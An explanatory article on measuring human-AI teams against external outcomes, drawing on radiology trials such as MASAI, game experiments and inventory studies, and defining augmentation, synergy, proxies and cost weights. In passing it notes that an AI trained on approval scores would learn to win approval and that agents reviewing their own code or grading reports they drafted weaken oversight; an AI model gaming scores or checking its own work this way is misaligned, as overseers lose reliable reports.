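# Measuring the Success of Human-AI Teams Against an External Objective

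## What it means to evaluate a human-AI team

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose joint work produces a single result that someone can score. Evaluating the team means scoring that result rather than the person or the AI separately. The subject grew out of psychology and human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Machine learning researchers began studying it seriously around 2019. In practice, evaluators usually want to know whether a person does better work with an AI than without it, and whether the AI would do even better alone.

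For example, *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial X-ray tool on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones brittle. Seven radiologists read 107 examinations twice, first on their own and then, eight weeks later, with the tool's output. The tool alone classed 74.8% of the examinations correctly, the radiologists alone averaged 83.4%, and the radiologists with the tool averaged 90.7%.

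Nobody could have worked out the radiologists' score with the tool from the two separate scores. The tool alone did worse than the radiologists, so a hospital that looked only at its score would have concluded that it could not help them. But the average radiologist wrongly reported a fracture in 9.9 of the 42 healthy examinations without the tool and in 4.7 with it. The tool alone raised 18 false alarms, so the radiologists were clearly not just copying it. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the unaided round always came first. The result also depends on whether one counts examinations or individual fractures. The radiologists found a slightly smaller share of the individual fractures with the tool (77.1%) than without it (79.9%).

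The ranking of the AI alone, the humans alone and the team can change with the task. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, asked three radiologists, two of them trainees, to look for an emergency in which one stretch of a child's bowel slides into the next. The AI alone caught 81.7% of the true cases, while the radiologists caught 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it. With the AI, the radiologists correctly cleared 93.0% of the children without the condition, up from 77.1%. But the detection rates imply that the average radiologist overruled a correct AI alarm in at least a third of the true cases.

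### The basic terms

An *external objective* is the outcome a team exists to achieve, judged by something other than the team's own opinion. A radiologist's feeling that the tool helped therefore doesn't establish that the team succeeded. Both studies checked answers against a source outside the team. Pauling and colleagues used the agreement of two senior radiologists who, unlike the seven readers, knew the reason for each scan and had any earlier images. Lee and colleagues used ultrasound.

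The objective is often slow, expensive or hard to observe, so evaluators score a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. In Sweden's MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, the AI-supported method detected 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Detection is a proxy because screening aims to reduce dangerous cancers later, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next appointment. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers reported this as "noninferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance, which is a weaker finding than an improvement.

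The *protocol* is the set of rules for the joint work: who acts first, what each side sees and who makes the final decision.

A human-AI team achieves *augmentation* when it does better than the person alone. It achieves *synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Each is measured as a difference between scores. The fracture readers achieved both, on average. The intussusception readers achieved augmentation at best. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, each of the three improved slightly with the AI's help but stayed well below the AI working alone. Synergy is most plausible when the person and the AI know different things. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, make this point about radiologists, who may have information about a patient that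 the AI lacks.

*Reliance* is how often the person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Over-reliance is adopting it more often than would give the best expected result, and under-reliance is adopting it less often than that. The overruled alarms in the intussusception study look like under-reliance.

### Four common protocols

In both X-ray studies the AI advised and the person decided, which is the arrangement researchers know best. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teaming. In 34, one person worked with one AI, and in 18, the person accepted or rejected a recommendation and made the final decision. In some designs the person answers before seeing the AI's answer, which records their unaided answer to the same case. Pauling and colleagues instead asked the radiologists in their aided round to look at the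 AI's output first.

Alternatively, the AI decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person, and the evaluation must check whether it passes on the right ones. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small maze in which an AI and a person each had a figure to move towards a shared target, and the AI chose on every turn which figure would move. Three strong models almost always moved their own figure when the person had no shorter route. When the person did have one, they gave the person the first move about 80% of the time. A weaker model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved the person often and more or less indiscriminately. A high rate of human involvement can therefore result from either good judgement or incompetence. The four human players had all co-written the paper, so the results are enough to make this point but not to estimate how the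 public would fare.

The MASAI trial used a milder form of the same idea. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. At least one radiologist still read every scan, but the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Some researchers want to go further in dividing the work. In an editorial publicised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol call for a clear separation of roles between AI systems and radiologists.

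When a person and an AI work by conversation, the person asks, the AI drafts, the person objects or adds a detail, and the result takes shape over many turns, so there is no single moment when the person accepts or rejects advice. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to label 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. People reworked the AI's output far more often than they used it unchanged. About half of the conversations contained friction, some of which was useful because it led to a clarification or a better draft. Blame and credit are hard to assign in this kind of work, since a bad result may start with a vague request.

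In the remaining protocol, the AI does the work and a person reviews it. Software is the main case. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in the bottleneck finding. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, which leaves little human-AI teamwork to evaluate if no person also reviews it.

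Real jobs mix these protocols, and the choice of protocol can change the result even when the AI is the same. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes Chen and Chan's experiment on creative work. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. When the model wrote the main draft instead, experts did worse because they anchored on what it had written. A team score therefore applies to a particular combination of people, AI and protocol.

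### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Paul Meehl provided an early model for this kind of test in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He gathered studies that compared clinicians' forecasts about people, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend, with forecasts from simple formulas. The formulas usually did as well or better. The comparison had an external objective because the forecasts could be checked against what happened. But it tested clinicians and formulas separately, so it did not show how well a person using a formula would do.

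Human factors researchers studied the problem in control rooms and cockpits. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and colleagues described supervisory control, in which a person sets the goals, watches an automated system and steps in when something goes wrong. They also drew up levels of automation, a scale of how much the machine does. Researchers in this field measured the operator's workload, awareness of the situation and time taken to recover control, which an accuracy score alone doesn't capture. A 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy is a standard citation for early evidence that people can perform worse with a machine's support than without it.

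A committee of the US National Academies brought much of this together for military use in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The committee held that an effective team performs better than either member alone, which is synergy. In the chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, it judged that teams will fall short of this unless people can predict the AI's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions based on its input and control it in time. In its discussion of measurement, the committee describes an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand.

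The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that calling AI a teammate misleads users, and he prefers terms such as "supertools" that describe the person as in charge. The committee answered that interdependence makes a group a team, and that the word doesn't imply equal authority. This dispute matters little for measurement, since the joint result gets the same score under either name. A more serious problem is that "team" covers too many kinds of arrangement. Hughes and Habli sorted their 54 experiments by how the members depended on each other, led and communicated. They found five main types, with several studies that fitted none, and a finding about one type may not apply to another.

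Machine learning researchers took up this question late. Kulveit and colleagues trace their work through Carroll and colleagues (2019), who used the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked* and found that agents built to cooperate with people scored far higher with human partners than agents that had only practised with copies of themselves. Bansal and colleagues (2021) then showed that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can lower the value of the team's work, because people struggle to predict when a complex model will be wrong.

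### Why the matter is pressing in 2026

AI systems now do a large part of the work in some fields. Anthropic put Claude's share of its code at 80% in June 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*), and a securities filing in October put Claude's share of the company's code contributions in September above 90%. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task an AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

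In a typical session, people still make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. Shao and colleagues found that the person led in 72% of conversations and the AI worked mostly alone in 18.2%. The first figure surely overstates how much people lead across all uses, because the data leave out Anthropic's agentic products, where the AI acts for long stretches unprompted. Among conversations with a task whose stakes they could assess, 56% were consequential or higher, meaning the work affects outsiders, is hard to undo or does serious harm if it goes wrong. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) preferred much the same division, with the AI doing large parts of an activity and a person keeping authority over the important decisions. People are also legally and morally responsible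 for the outcome.

Testing of human-AI teams has not kept up with the spread of AI in radiology. The field accounts for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026, as Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports. Yet most radiology studies still evaluate the algorithm in isolation, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026). One comparison in *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, drew on 29 evaluations of AI alone, seven of people alone and only three of people with AI, which is the arrangement hospitals use.

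### The argument for testing teams

In a position paper published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Kulveit and colleagues argue against evaluating AI alone by default. Haupt and Brynjolfsson had made a similar call for "centaur evaluations" in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025). Kulveit and colleagues write that researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once an AI working alone beats a human baseline. They think this convention pushes developers towards replacing people, since benchmarks influence what developers build. It also hides qualities that matter only when an AI works with people, such as asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping the person learn, and it misses dangers that arise from the combination. For example, tests of whether an AI could help someone build a bioweapon are already team evaluations, and testing the AI alone would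 greatly underestimate the risk.

They do not propose to drop solo tests. Their scheme has three tiers:

1. Standalone benchmarks screen for basic capability, quickly and cheaply.
2. Surrogates for team evaluation, such as AI models that imitate human users, let developers try out designs at moderate cost.
3. Trials with real participants assess systems that are close to deployment, or set a baseline in a new field.

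They suggest a first project that uses real software issues from public code repositories and compares four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working together live, and a person and an AI taking turns. Including the AI alone is important because the results can then be unfavorable to the team, as they were for the intussusception readers, so the conclusion the proposers hope for isn't built into the test.

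The obvious objection is that recruiting people, getting ethical approval and measuring their work takes far longer than running a model on a fixed set of questions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can share platforms, that clinical trials have already created a market for recruiting participants quickly, and that few model versions need the third tier. They also rely on surrogates, though they concede that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real people. Surrogates therefore save less time than they could, because researchers have to run some of the trials a surrogate was supposed to replace to learn whether it works.

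People also differ in skill, motivation and strategy, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues reply that psychologists and medical researchers have long handled such variation with adequate samples and with designs that test the same person under each condition. This reply is mostly sound. They add that evaluators could score how well an AI adapts to different users, which is worth knowing but answers a different question and doesn't make the original comparison less noisy. Their most useful remark may be that people vary in their skill at working with AI, and that evaluators need a way to measure this skill before they can interpret much else.

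Among the proposed metrics, outcome quality can serve as an external objective, but satisfaction and a sense of control cannot, because they are the team's opinion of itself even when a questionnaire records them carefully.

Evaluating a human-AI team follows a fairly fixed order. The evaluator states the objective, chooses an outcome to score, and decides what to compare the team with. After running a trial with real people, the evaluator counts who corrected whom and estimates how well the team could have done with the same information. Conversations and long tasks need their own scoring methods, and simulated users need to be checked against real ones. Testing whether AI helps people with dangerous tasks, or how well people supervise AI, raises further design problems. If a developer wants to train or select AI systems on the resulting score, someone has to find out what behaviour it would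 reward by mistake.

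## Stating the objective and choosing the outcome to score

To score a purpose such as "help radiologists read mammograms", an evaluator has to name an outcome, say who or what judges it and when, and decide how much weight to give each kind of error and each hour of human time. The MASAI breast-screening trial shows how specific these choices need to be. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers (those found between screenings), with a two-year cut-off for women who had no further screening scheduled. The researchers used pathology reports and a cancer registry to determine who had cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that they also decided beforehand that AI-supported reading could lead to at most 20% more interval cancers and still pass.

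An evaluator who doesn't specify how much each type of error and the human's time should count still sets those weights by choosing a metric. Plain accuracy, for instance, counts a missed cancer the same as an unnecessary recall and gives human time no weight.

### What errors and time cost

In an invented example, two teams read the same 1,000 scans, of which 20 show cancer. Each unnecessary recall counts as a loss of 1 unit, and each minute of reading counts as a loss of 0.05 units.

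| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 2 | 4 |
| Healthy people recalled | 60 | 30 |
| Reading time (minutes) | 1,000 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 150 | 135 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 50 | 210 | 255 |

Team B is more accurate, but accuracy is a poor guide here because a team that cleared everybody without looking would reach 98.0% and miss all 20 cancers. Comparing total costs is more useful. Recalls and reading time cost Team A 60 + 50 = 110 units and Team B 30 + 25 = 55. Team A misses two fewer cancers, so the totals are equal when each miss costs 55 / 2 = 27.5 units. Team B has the lower total if a miss costs less than that, and Team A does if it costs more. If the evaluator had ignored reading time, the totals would have been equal at 30 / 2 = 15 units.

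The tie point is worth publishing, because readers who disagree about how bad a missed cancer is can still see which team they should prefer. The people who bear the consequences, such as patients, clinicians and whoever pays, should set the weights. They should write them down before anyone sees the results, since someone who knows the results can often find a weight that favours the team they like.

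Which team scores better also depends on how common cancer is. Suppose only 5 of the 1,000 scans showed cancer, roughly the rate that ordinary reading detected in MASAI, and both teams kept their error rates. Team A would then score better only if a miss had a weight of more than about 110. Researchers often test on sets with extra cancers added, which makes the team that misses fewer look better than it would in practice.

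### What makes an outcome external

An outcome isn't external if its score would rise when the person and the AI agreed that their work was good, even though the work hadn't changed. The team's satisfaction, its self-reported trust, and the rate at which the person and the AI agree all fail this test. Some measures that look objective have a similar problem because the team influences the scoring. A software team that writes its own tests can pass by writing easy ones, and an AI may grade a report it helped draft. A customer's satisfaction can be external, though, if the purpose is to please the customer and the customer isn't on the team.

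People can misjudge even simple facts about their own work. Software developers in a METR trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The best-known demonstration that opinions can differ from results uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, the partners may exchange only a few fixed kinds of hint, and together they score up to 25 points. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two AI partners without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed rules that a programmer had written. Other-Play had learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with points as the reward) and had the best record for playing with unfamiliar AI partners.

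The researchers expected Other-Play, the learned partner, to score higher than SmartBot and to be more popular. The scores showed no significant difference (a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 71% of the time), and people preferred SmartBot on nearly every question. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that people felt negatively about Other-Play even when the team scored well. With 29 participants, the study couldn't establish that the two partners were equally good, but the difference in preference was clear.

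*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger experiment by the same group, with 241 people and eight AI partners. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about it. Even so, the score correlated at only 0.35 with how people rated the teamwork. The correlation fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out a partner that moved at random, which means the score then accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Some learned partners were among the highest rated, contrary to the impression left by the first experiment. People seem to react strongly to visible blunders. Partners that more often threw away a card they knew to be playable got much lower ratings, although such discards were rare for every partner except the random one.

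People also sometimes preferred a lower-scoring partner in a game where a person and an AI chase moving targets for a joint score. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that ignored the person's intentions with four that adjusted to them. When at most five targets were on the screen, the AI that ignored intentions produced the best team score, but people chose it in only 20% of pairings. They disliked it when the AI took targets they were already pursuing, and they preferred partners whose own score was close to theirs. One of the AIs that adjusted did well on both measures. It came a close second on team score, and people chose it 65% of the time.

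Ratings can mislead even about cooperation, which players might be expected to judge well. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), participants on average felt that their AI partners had tried to cooperate with them, but the record of their moves showed that the teams had not used cooperative strategies. Better questionnaires won't solve this problem, because they still measure perception, even if they measure it more dependably. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), for example, presents scales for perceived cooperation that draw on data from 409 participants.

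Preference still matters, since people may abandon a partner they can't stand. An evaluator who worries about that can count how many people still use the system after three months. Mixing approval into the main score is riskier, especially if a developer later trains an AI on that score, because the training would teach the AI to win approval.

### Where the right answer comes from

Scoring a team against an external outcome requires a source of correct answers. The usual sources differ a good deal in how quickly they provide answers and in the kinds of errors they introduce.

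| Source | Delay | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later events, such as a cancer that appears after a normal scan | Months to decades | High, because many people need long follow-up | Rare events leave wide uncertainty, and other causes interfere |
| Laboratory tests, such as a biopsy | Days to weeks | Moderate to high, and sometimes a burden on the patient | Only the people someone sends for testing get an answer |
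| Expert panels | Days to months | High for each case | Experts disagree, and can share the same blind spots |
| Automatic checks, such as software tests | Seconds to hours | Low once someone has written them | Work can pass the check and still fail in use |
| User ratings | Almost none | Low | They record an impression of the work |

Good studies often combine sources of outcome data. In MASAI, biopsies showed which of the recalled women had cancer. Women with normal results don't get biopsies, so the researchers could find missed cancers only by waiting for them to appear. Biopsies alone would have revealed no missed cancers, which would have made the screening look more accurate than it was.

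When correct answers come late or are too expensive to obtain, *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) suggests checking a sample of cases or using signals such as how often the person and the AI disagree. A random sample is a sound solution, but disagreement is much weaker evidence because it rises both when the AI gets worse and when people get more careful.

Another problem is that reference answers made with AI help can repeat the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 scans wrong, and the experts who write the reference answers see its output first and accept five of its mistakes. The AI now scores 95% instead of 90%, and a radiologist who rightly overrules it on those five scans loses five points. The bias therefore penalizes people on the cases where they add the most. Experts should give their answers before they see any AI output. If they have already seen it, a second group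 can re-examine a random sample without the AI to at least estimate the bias.

Laboratory tests only partly avoid this problem. Lång and colleagues plan to store the MASAI mammograms and test newer algorithms against the trial's outcomes. A biopsy result doesn't depend on an AI, but in one half of the trial an AI influenced which women had a biopsy. If a newer algorithm detects a slow-growing cancer that everyone missed in 2021 and that didn't appear during follow-up, the detection will count as a false alarm because the trial's records show no cancer.

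### MASAI: a quick proxy and a slow outcome

Between April 2021 and December 2022, MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either AI-supported reading or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Software made the assignment after a radiographer had taken the images. The women and the radiographers didn't know the allocation, but the radiologists did. In the AI group, the AI sorted scans for single or double reading and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk ones. Radiologists looked at each scan without the marks before switching them on. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read.

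The software failed on 342 examinations, so those women received standard reading, but the researchers still counted them in the AI group. That is the right choice for measuring how the whole arrangement performs, because a hospital would have software failures too.

The table combines these results with the final ones from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Recalls without cancer are all recalls minus detected cancers.

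| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancer detection was a proxy that the researchers could measure quickly. After about 80,000 women had enrolled, they had preliminary detection figures within a week of extracting the data. They could have stopped the trial if the detection rate with AI had fallen to 3 per 1,000, but it was 6.1. Measuring interval cancers took far longer, because each woman needed two years of follow-up and the registry data took another six months to be complete. Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results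 about three years after the last woman enrolled.

The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported reading was noninferior because 18% is within the 20% margin, but the trial did not show a reduction. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) nevertheless reported that the AI "achieved a 12% reduction", and Lund University headlined its announcement with "fewer missed cancer cases".

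The proxy and the outcome are consistent in direction but differ greatly in size. Screening with AI detected 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Most of the extra cancers detected would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years. The next screening may have caught some of them anyway, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused trouble, in which case the women may have been treated unnecessarily. Chance may also account for part of the gap.

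Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance about overdiagnosis. The AI group had more in situ cancers (68 against 45), which have not spread into surrounding tissue, but no more of the lowest grade, which are the most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should help settle the matter, because if the AI mostly found cancers early, fewer should remain to be found next time.

Sensitivity needs the same caution because it is the share of all known cancers that screening caught, so it rises whenever screening detects more, whether or not the extra cancers matter. With 93 interval cancers instead of 82, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%, well above the control group's. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* finds a similar fault in the commonly used proportion of cancers diagnosed at an advanced stage. Overdiagnosed cancers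 enlarge the total, so the proportion falls even if nobody benefits. Counting per person randomised, as MASAI's main outcome does, avoids this.

Interval cancers are themselves a proxy for deaths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the three MASAI analyses used breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint. According to *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, screening trials that measure deaths typically follow people for one to two decades, by which time the technology may be obsolete. That risk is greater for AI than for most technologies. Two years of follow-up looks like a defensible compromise, provided nobody describes the result as lives saved.

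Lång and colleagues also valued time in MASAI, though indirectly, when they set the 20% margin by weighing workload against interval cancers. At the control group's rate, the margin allowed for about 19 extra interval cancers in the AI group, which ended up needing some 48,000 fewer readings. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, that is roughly one extra interval cancer allowed for every 50 hours of reading saved. The hours are an estimate, because the researchers counted readings but did not time them. Some people will find this ratio too generous, and calculating it makes it easier to debate.

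### Several measures or one

Lee argues that no single score can show whether a team is ready for real use and proposes four groups of measures. Outcome measures cover the quality of the final decisions. Reliance measures cover how people used the AI's advice, and safety measures cover harm and near misses, such as when a person changes a correct answer to a wrong one because of the AI's advice. Learning measures track how people change with practice.

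These groups catch things that a final score misses. Two teams might both get 90% of cases right, one because the person checks the advice and the other because the person copies an AI that is right 90% of the time. The second team has no protection if the AI gets worse. A final score can also hide a loss of skill. Sánchez describes a trial in which AI raised the detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a separate study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. That was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop, but scoring only the assisted work would have missed it.

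In the military framework *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) imagine a drone that finds survivors in a collapsed building, a robot that pulls them out and a medic who treats them. A successful rescue doesn't show how close the team came to failing, for instance because a machine had nearly run out of power. They therefore recommend measuring what the team is capable of and how its members interact, as well as what it achieves.

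The resulting list is so long that an AI could appear to help by chance. Wojton and colleagues name 25 measures for the team alone, from "information flow" to "agency shifting", and add separate lists for the human and the machine. Suppose an AI makes no difference, and an evaluator tests it on 25 unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The chance of at least one significant result in the AI's favour is about 47%. Real measures overlap, which usually lowers that figure, but an evaluator who can also choose how to calculate each one can raise it again. This can happen without dishonesty, because people easily believe that the measure that came out well was the important one all along.

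Lee presents the four groups as a starting point, but wants well-judged reliance to be a primary target of evaluation. Using it as the main score seems a mistake, because a person can judge perfectly when to trust a poor AI and still get poor results. Reliance belongs among the secondary measures, where it helps explain why a team succeeded or failed.

An evaluator should choose one primary outcome and write it down before collecting any data, together with its judge, its date, its cost weights and the smallest difference that would matter. A public registry is the best place for this, and MASAI used one. Because MASAI stated that its primary outcome was interval cancers, a reader can tell the 12% headline from the actual finding. The evaluator can then add a few secondary measures to explain the result, and should report all of them, including the unfavorable ones. If some harm is too serious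 to trade against anything else, a fixed limit works better than another secondary measure. An example is the detection rate at which the Swedish researchers could have stopped their trial.

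## Choosing what to compare the team with

A team that gets 78% of cases right may be a success or a waste of effort, depending on what would have happened without it. Let H be the score of the person alone, A the score of the AI alone and T the score of the team, all on the same outcome. The two standard comparisons are:

- augmentation = T − H
- synergy = T − max(H, A), where max(H, A) is the larger of the two solo scores

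Suppose H = 70, A = 80 and T = 78. Augmentation is 78 − 70 = 8 and synergy is 78 − 80 = −2. Working with the AI raised the person's score by 8 points, but the AI alone would have scored 2 points more than the team. If the person is the stronger member, max(H, A) equals H and both comparisons give the same number. They differ only when the AI is stronger, which an evaluator can't determine without testing the AI alone.

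H and A are estimates, and the larger of two estimates is often too high by chance. Suppose the person and the AI would both score 75 in the long run, and each estimate has a standard error (its typical chance error) of 2 points. The larger estimate will average about 76.1, so a team that also scores 75 will appear, on average, to do 1.1 points worse than the better of the two. It is safer to report T − H and T − A separately, each with its own confidence interval, and to claim synergy only if both are clearly above zero.

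### Which alternative is available

Both formulas subtract the score of the best alternative that the organisation could use. If it is allowed to let the AI work alone, synergy is the right test. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, point out that people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems usually expect the team to beat both members, because otherwise they would use the better one. If a shop gets the scores above when sorting product photographs, it should therefore let the AI sort them alone, unless the person contributes something that the score leaves out.

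If the AI can't work alone for legal, ethical or safety reasons, the right test is augmentation. A is still worth measuring, because whoever makes or reviews the rule that gives a person the final say ought to know how much accuracy is lost. In the example, the loss is A − T = 2. In their preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), the same researchers also consider augmentation appropriate for high-stakes work where people may prevent rare but very serious errors. This is less convincing, because if the organisation could let the AI work alone, the evaluator can give those errors a heavy weight in the score and then test for synergy as usual.

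The alternative to a human-AI team is often a person working with a second person, as in MASAI, or with an older tool. If a pair of people scored 79 in the example, the human-AI team would score 1 point lower despite its augmentation of 8. The human-AI team might still be the better choice if the second person costs much more than the AI.

The person's solo score can also change during a study. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes fact-checkers who got 75.1% of items right without help in an early round and 82.7% in a later one, after practice. The kind of AI help that had previously worked best then gave no significant improvement. Comparing the later team scores with the earlier solo scores would have credited the AI with gains that came from practice. People working alone and people working with the AI therefore need the same amount of practice.

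To measure how well the team could have done, evaluators need a different comparison. They use either oracle selection (a hypothetical team that picks the right answer whenever either member has it) or the rational benchmark (the best expected score achievable with the same information).

### Group averages and individual people

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a classroom game in which 69 participants decided how much of a product to order in each period. Ordering too little loses sales, and ordering too much adds storage costs. The score is the profit as a share of what someone would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over. Participants played up to three games, each under a different arrangement, and the researchers also ran the software alone on the same games.

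| Who places the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Planning algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Language model that sees the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| Person who sees the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Person who sees advice from the algorithm and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

People who saw both kinds of advice scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better alternative, a synergy of 0.050, or about 10%. The 0.484 is slightly above the 0.482 in the table because Baek and colleagues picked the better alternative separately for each game. When people only gave guidance every few periods, the team scored no better than the language model alone, so the gain depended on the protocol.

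The "human-only" arm in this calculation is the person with the planning algorithm. This is a reasonable baseline for a company that already uses planning software and wants to know whether to add a language model. But nobody in the experiment ordered without a tool, so the results can't show how either arrangement compares with a person working unaided.

Group averages can also show a synergy even if no individual beats both their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose the AI scores 80, half the people score 60 alone and the other half score 90. The average person scores 75, so the AI is the baseline. If the weaker people copy the AI and score 80, while the stronger people ignore it and score 90, the teams average 85. That is a synergy of 5 points, but no team beat its own better member. An employer who knew which people were strong could get the same 85 without any teamwork.

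To rule this out, the evaluator has to compare each person's team score with the higher of that person's solo score and the AI's, and average the differences. Baek and colleagues estimated this average as 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022 in the three games, and only the first was clearly different from zero. The mean of the three is about 0.019, well under half of the 0.050 in the group comparison. Much of the apparent synergy may therefore come from participants who would have beaten the AI anyway. However, the individual comparison understates synergy a little, because a lucky solo game raises the baseline but an unlucky one can't lower it below the AI's score.

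Nobody played the same game both with and without the language model, so Baek and colleagues couldn't see who benefited. Instead, they calculated the minimum share of people who must have benefited. Suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or less if they took the better of their own result and the AI's, but only 40% of teams score 0.5 or less. Then at least 30% of people must have risen above 0.5 by working with the AI. The researchers made this comparison at the score where the gap was largest, and estimated that at least 60%, 30% and 36% of people benefited in the three games. These minimums are probably too high. Each is the largest gap between two groups of about 20 people, and since it can never be negative, chance alone would usually make it positive.

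### What happens across many experiments

Researchers who want to pool experiments need a common scale, because one experiment scores accuracy, another minutes and another the quality of a text. The usual choice is a standardised effect size. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary within the groups. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for the bias that small samples cause, as *Evaluation of various estimators for standardized mean difference in meta-analysis* (2020) explains. With S for the pooled standard deviation and N for the total number of people in both groups, a close approximation for augmentation is:

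g = (T − H) / S × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

If T = 78, H = 70, S = 16 and N = 40, then d is 8 / 16 = 0.5 and g is 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means that the average assisted person does better than about 69% of unassisted people. But the same 8 points would give a g of 0.98 if scores varied half as much. A large g can therefore come from very similar participants, so anyone deciding whether to buy a system needs the difference in its original units.

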